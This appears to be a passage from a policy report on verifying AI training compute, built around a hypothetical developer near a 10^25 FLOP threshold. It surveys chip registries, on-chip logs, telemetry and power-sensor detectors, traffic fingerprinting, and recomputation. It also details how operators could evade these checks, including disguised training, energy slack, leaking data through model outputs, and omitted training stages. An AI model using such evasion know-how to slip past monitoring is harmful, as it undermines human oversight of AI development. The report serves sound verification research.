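Even if every record confirmed 27% utilisation and the total matched Calder's declaration, Calder could have rented another 1,000 H100s from a third provider for 40 days. At 40% utilisation, those chips would add 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and take the model over the threshold, but this compute would not appear in A's or B's logs.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore divides verification into checking that declared uses of compute are accurate and checking that there are no undeclared ones. Better logs from A and B help only with the first. To check for undeclared uses, an authority needs to know who else owns a significant number of chips.

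### Shavit's proposal

Many later proposals build on Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which combines a chip registry, on-chip logs, inspections and recomputation. The system would work as follows:

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory and record each chip's owner in a directory.
2. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in software) saves a copy of the model weights in its memory. It also logs a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the copy.
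3. The developer keeps a "training transcript" containing the training data in order, the settings, and weights saved at intervals.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory, check their serial numbers, read the hashes and look for tampering.
5. On a computing cluster that both sides trust, they rerun short segments of the training and check that the results closely match the saved weights.

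The hashes could show which of provider A's chips worked on Calder's model, and the transcript would show how much training Calder did.

Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors must check to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP within 30 days of its end. A run of that size lasting a year would need at least 314 H100s, which is about 0.3% of the chips if the owner has 100,000. A chip used in the run has a 95% chance of logging the weights in any 30-day period. Each inspection therefore has about a 0.3% chance of finding evidence, so inspectors would have to make 771 inspections a year.

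This result applies only to runs of at least twice the threshold, because weights saved before a run crosses the threshold are not evidence of a violation. At 40% utilisation, Calder's run would exceed the threshold by only a third. Inspectors could set a lower threshold to catch smaller violations, but halving it would roughly double the number of inspections.

Several owners could also contribute a few chips each to the same run. Shavit suggests that an international body could treat all owners' chips as one pool. For runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP and a world stock of 10 million chips, he estimates that this would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

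The plan has important weaknesses. Many existing chips lack the security features it needs, and developers might be able to forge a transcript. The firmware also cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computation, so some chips would need an exemption from logging.

### Chip registries and inspections

Shavit's plan uses a registry to deal with undeclared chips. The registry is easiest to keep accurate at the factory, since fewer than two dozen plants could make suitable chips in 2023. Resales and breakages make it harder to maintain later. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's export records show cumulative shipments, not what is at a site today, and that its record-keeping rules do not generally require inventory logs.

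Even a perfect registry would list chip owners, not their customers. The AI Office could learn from it that a third provider had enough H100s to matter, but not whether Calder had rented any. To rule that out, the AI Office would need every large owner to provide either a usage record or a statement that Calder was not a customer.

Inspections can test a registry, but a serial number doesn't prove that the right chip is present. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme involved replacing the missing equipment with non-working replicas with serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection. Inspectors should therefore check that equipment works and confirm the identity of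 the people showing them around.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by their hardware characteristics instead of a stored digital key, which someone with physical access might be able to extract. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

### Signed logs and built-in readings

Chips could count their own operations and sign the result. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a log that combines counts from many chips and also records data entering the cluster. Without a record of incoming data, a developer could bring in the results of earlier training as ordinary data and leave out the computation behind them. If Calder moved a half-trained model from provider A to provider B, B's log would show that data had arrived. A log covering a million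 separate sources would need only about 30 megabytes.

This is still a design. A signed log is only as trustworthy as the chip that produces it, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) notes that the necessary tamper-resistant hardware and monitoring firmware do not exist yet.

Nvidia chips already report power use, temperature, memory use and other readings. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine of these readings every second in 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, although it was less reliable on some disguised training. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training, which would mean about 300 false alarms for a provider that ran 10,000 non-training jobs.

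This method suits a provider checking a customer, because the customer does not control the readings. The provider could use it to test Calder's claim that some chip-hours went into running other models, but not to separate failed experiments from the final run, since both involve training. The method also doesn't count operations.

The readings are less useful if the provider is helping to hide the work, because it could replace them with false ones. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores an alternative for that case, which is to give chips test tasks and infer how busy they are from timing and memory measurements.

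### Power measurements

An auditor can attach its own sensor to a chip's power supply instead of relying on the operator's readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested this approach on one Nvidia H200. The detector was 97% accurate at distinguishing between training AI models, running finished ones and non-AI computation, based on 930 five-second recordings. This suggests that a sensor on each chip can distinguish workloads that are difficult to tell apart with a meter for the whole building.

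They then tried four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28–69%. For three of the four, a detector trained on the other disguises caught the training at least 99% of the time. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed small training updates into the normal running of a model, and the detector caught it in 48–88% of cases. Adding a rule raised this to at least 98%, but the researchers designed the rule after studying that disguise, so it might not work as well against a new one. The method also requires access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site.

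Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on permitted work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, it detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but at that rate, monitoring each of provider A's 4,000 chips separately would produce about 450 false alarms an hour. The method can also fail without any warning if the operator secretly trains a model while the auditor is recording the permitted work.

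These tests identify the type of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham ask how much hidden computation a power reading can rule out, which is closer to the problem with Calder's declaration. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. An operator can do the declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saves on hidden work. The energy limit on hidden work, as a share of the machine's capacity, is:

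**Hidden share ≤ h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + overhead allowance**

Here *h* is the utilisation of the declared work, *r_high* and *r_low* are the most and least energy a declared operation could use, and *r_hidden* is the least a hidden operation could use. The overhead allowance covers uncertainty about cooling and idle power. Hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free, so the actual limit is the lower of the energy limit and the time limit.

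On Nvidia A100 chips, a verifier using power readings alone could miss hidden work equal to up to 116% of declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. When the verifier also had the strongest additional checks, such as rerunning the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9%. If that share also applied to H100s, providers A and B could still hide 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding this to Calder's declaration would give 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so even with the strongest checks the verifier could not confirm that Calder had stayed under the threshold.

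### Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic

Another option is to monitor what enters and leaves the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a study partly from Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab, proposes a device that would hash all this traffic. The auditor would receive only the hashes, but could later pick some at random and require the operator to submit the original data to a secure facility, which would check whether the declared work could have produced that data.

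If an operator misreported a share *p* of its records, the chance of catching at least one in *k* random checks would be:

**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. The number of checks needed does not depend on total traffic, which makes the method attractive for large sites.

The device is meant to stop an operator from secretly exporting the results of undeclared work, not to count operations. An operator could still hide information in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a site with 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. They assume the device covers every external connection, and they do not try to find undeclared chips elsewhere.

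Nobody has yet validated the complete design with a working device. The researchers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the upfront cost of monitoring the connections at a data centre's boundary would be less than 0.01% of the facility's price. Monitoring traffic between chips inside the building would be harder because there is much more of it.

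Limits on network speed could support a claim that chips were only running finished models, but the limits would have to be in place before the work began. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, reports experiments in which slow connections hindered training but still allowed chips to run finished models.

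### Recomputing samples of training

Rerunning part of a training run can show whether a developer did the work it declared, and it links the computation to a particular model. It also gives the number of operations per training step, which an auditor can multiply by the number of steps to get the total without guessing utilisation.

Exact recomputation is difficult because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. *OPEN-1B* (2026) trained a small language model with every operation in a fixed order so that an auditor could reproduce the run exactly. On six nodes (groups of chips), the run processed 169,400 tokens per second while recording a hash at every step, compared with 217,400 without the hashes. Exchanging results between nodes in a fixed order took 1.13 times as long as the standard method on two nodes, but 3.54 times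 on six. Provider A's 4,000 chips would probably fill hundreds of nodes, so the slowdown at that scale is uncertain.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces the work of checking by combining quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional demands to rerun part of its training. The paper reports minimal overhead for models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applies selective reruns to outsourced fine-tuning and uses sealed training records to help choose which intervals to check. There are no published results for either method on a run the size of Calder's.

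Recomputation can also miss a stage that the developer leaves out. If Calder left the first third of its training out of its report and presented the weights from the end of that stage as its starting point, every remaining step could pass the test. Shavit would require developers to generate their starting weights from a short code that inspectors can use to reproduce them, so partly trained weights would fail the check.

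*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, describes a system that combines network monitoring with recomputation. The operator would have to commit to its records before the auditor chose which ones to check. Each record would link a computation to particular hardware and a time, information missing from the logs of A and B.

### Three ways to share the records

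Authorities could obtain the providers' information in three ways:

| Route | What the AI Office would receive | What it would require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sharing between authorities | Both usage logs | Authorities that hold the logs and may pass them on | Exposes business secrets |
| Trusted third party | A combined total and an explanation of it | An auditor that all sides accept | The AI Office must rely on the auditor's work |
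| Yes-or-no answer | Whether the total exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP | An agreed formula and reliable inputs | Gives little help in explaining an unexpected answer |

Direct sharing would let the AI Office compare dates, correct account names and ask follow-up questions. But authorities in Malaysia and the United States would first have to collect the logs, and their confidentiality rules might prevent them from passing the logs on. The logs would also show when Calder trained its model and how many chips it used, which is information competitors would want. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* suggests a government programme for cloud providers to share information and catch split training runs, but a national programme would not cover a provider abroad.

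A third party could see both logs without sharing them with every authority. It could confirm that the two accounts belonged to Calder, apply measured utilisation and report the uncertainty in the total. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could accredit private auditors, though no such system exists. They judge that audits of the computing capacity cloud providers supply to each customer are moderately effective but relatively invasive. An auditor that held many companies' logs would also be an attractive target for hackers.

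In the simplest yes-or-no system, an auditor would do the calculation and disclose only the answer. A more private system could combine encrypted figures from A and B without revealing either log to anyone. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, could let customers prove specific facts about their work to a provider or regulator.

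Adding two sets of chip-hours privately takes little computation, but proving privately that a whole training run took place as declared is much harder. In 2023, Shavit considered cryptographic methods too inefficient for the largest models. *ReplayAudit* lists newer private proofs for a form of fine-tuning that trains only a few parameters, but such fine-tuning takes far less computation than training Calder's model from scratch.

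Keeping the inputs private also doesn't make them correct. For Calder, the answer would be "no" at 27% utilisation and "yes" at 40%, so someone would still have to measure utilisation and decide which chip-hours to count. An authority could also get around the privacy protection by asking repeatedly with different thresholds. Seven questions would narrow the total to within 1% of the chips' maximum capacity, so the rules would need to limit the number of questions.

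A yes-or-no answer therefore works best for routine checks of models far from a threshold. For a case as close as Calder's, a third-party auditor would be more useful because it could explain how utilisation and the choice of which jobs to count affect the result. The AI Office would need the full logs only if it disputed the auditor's findings or opened a formal investigation.
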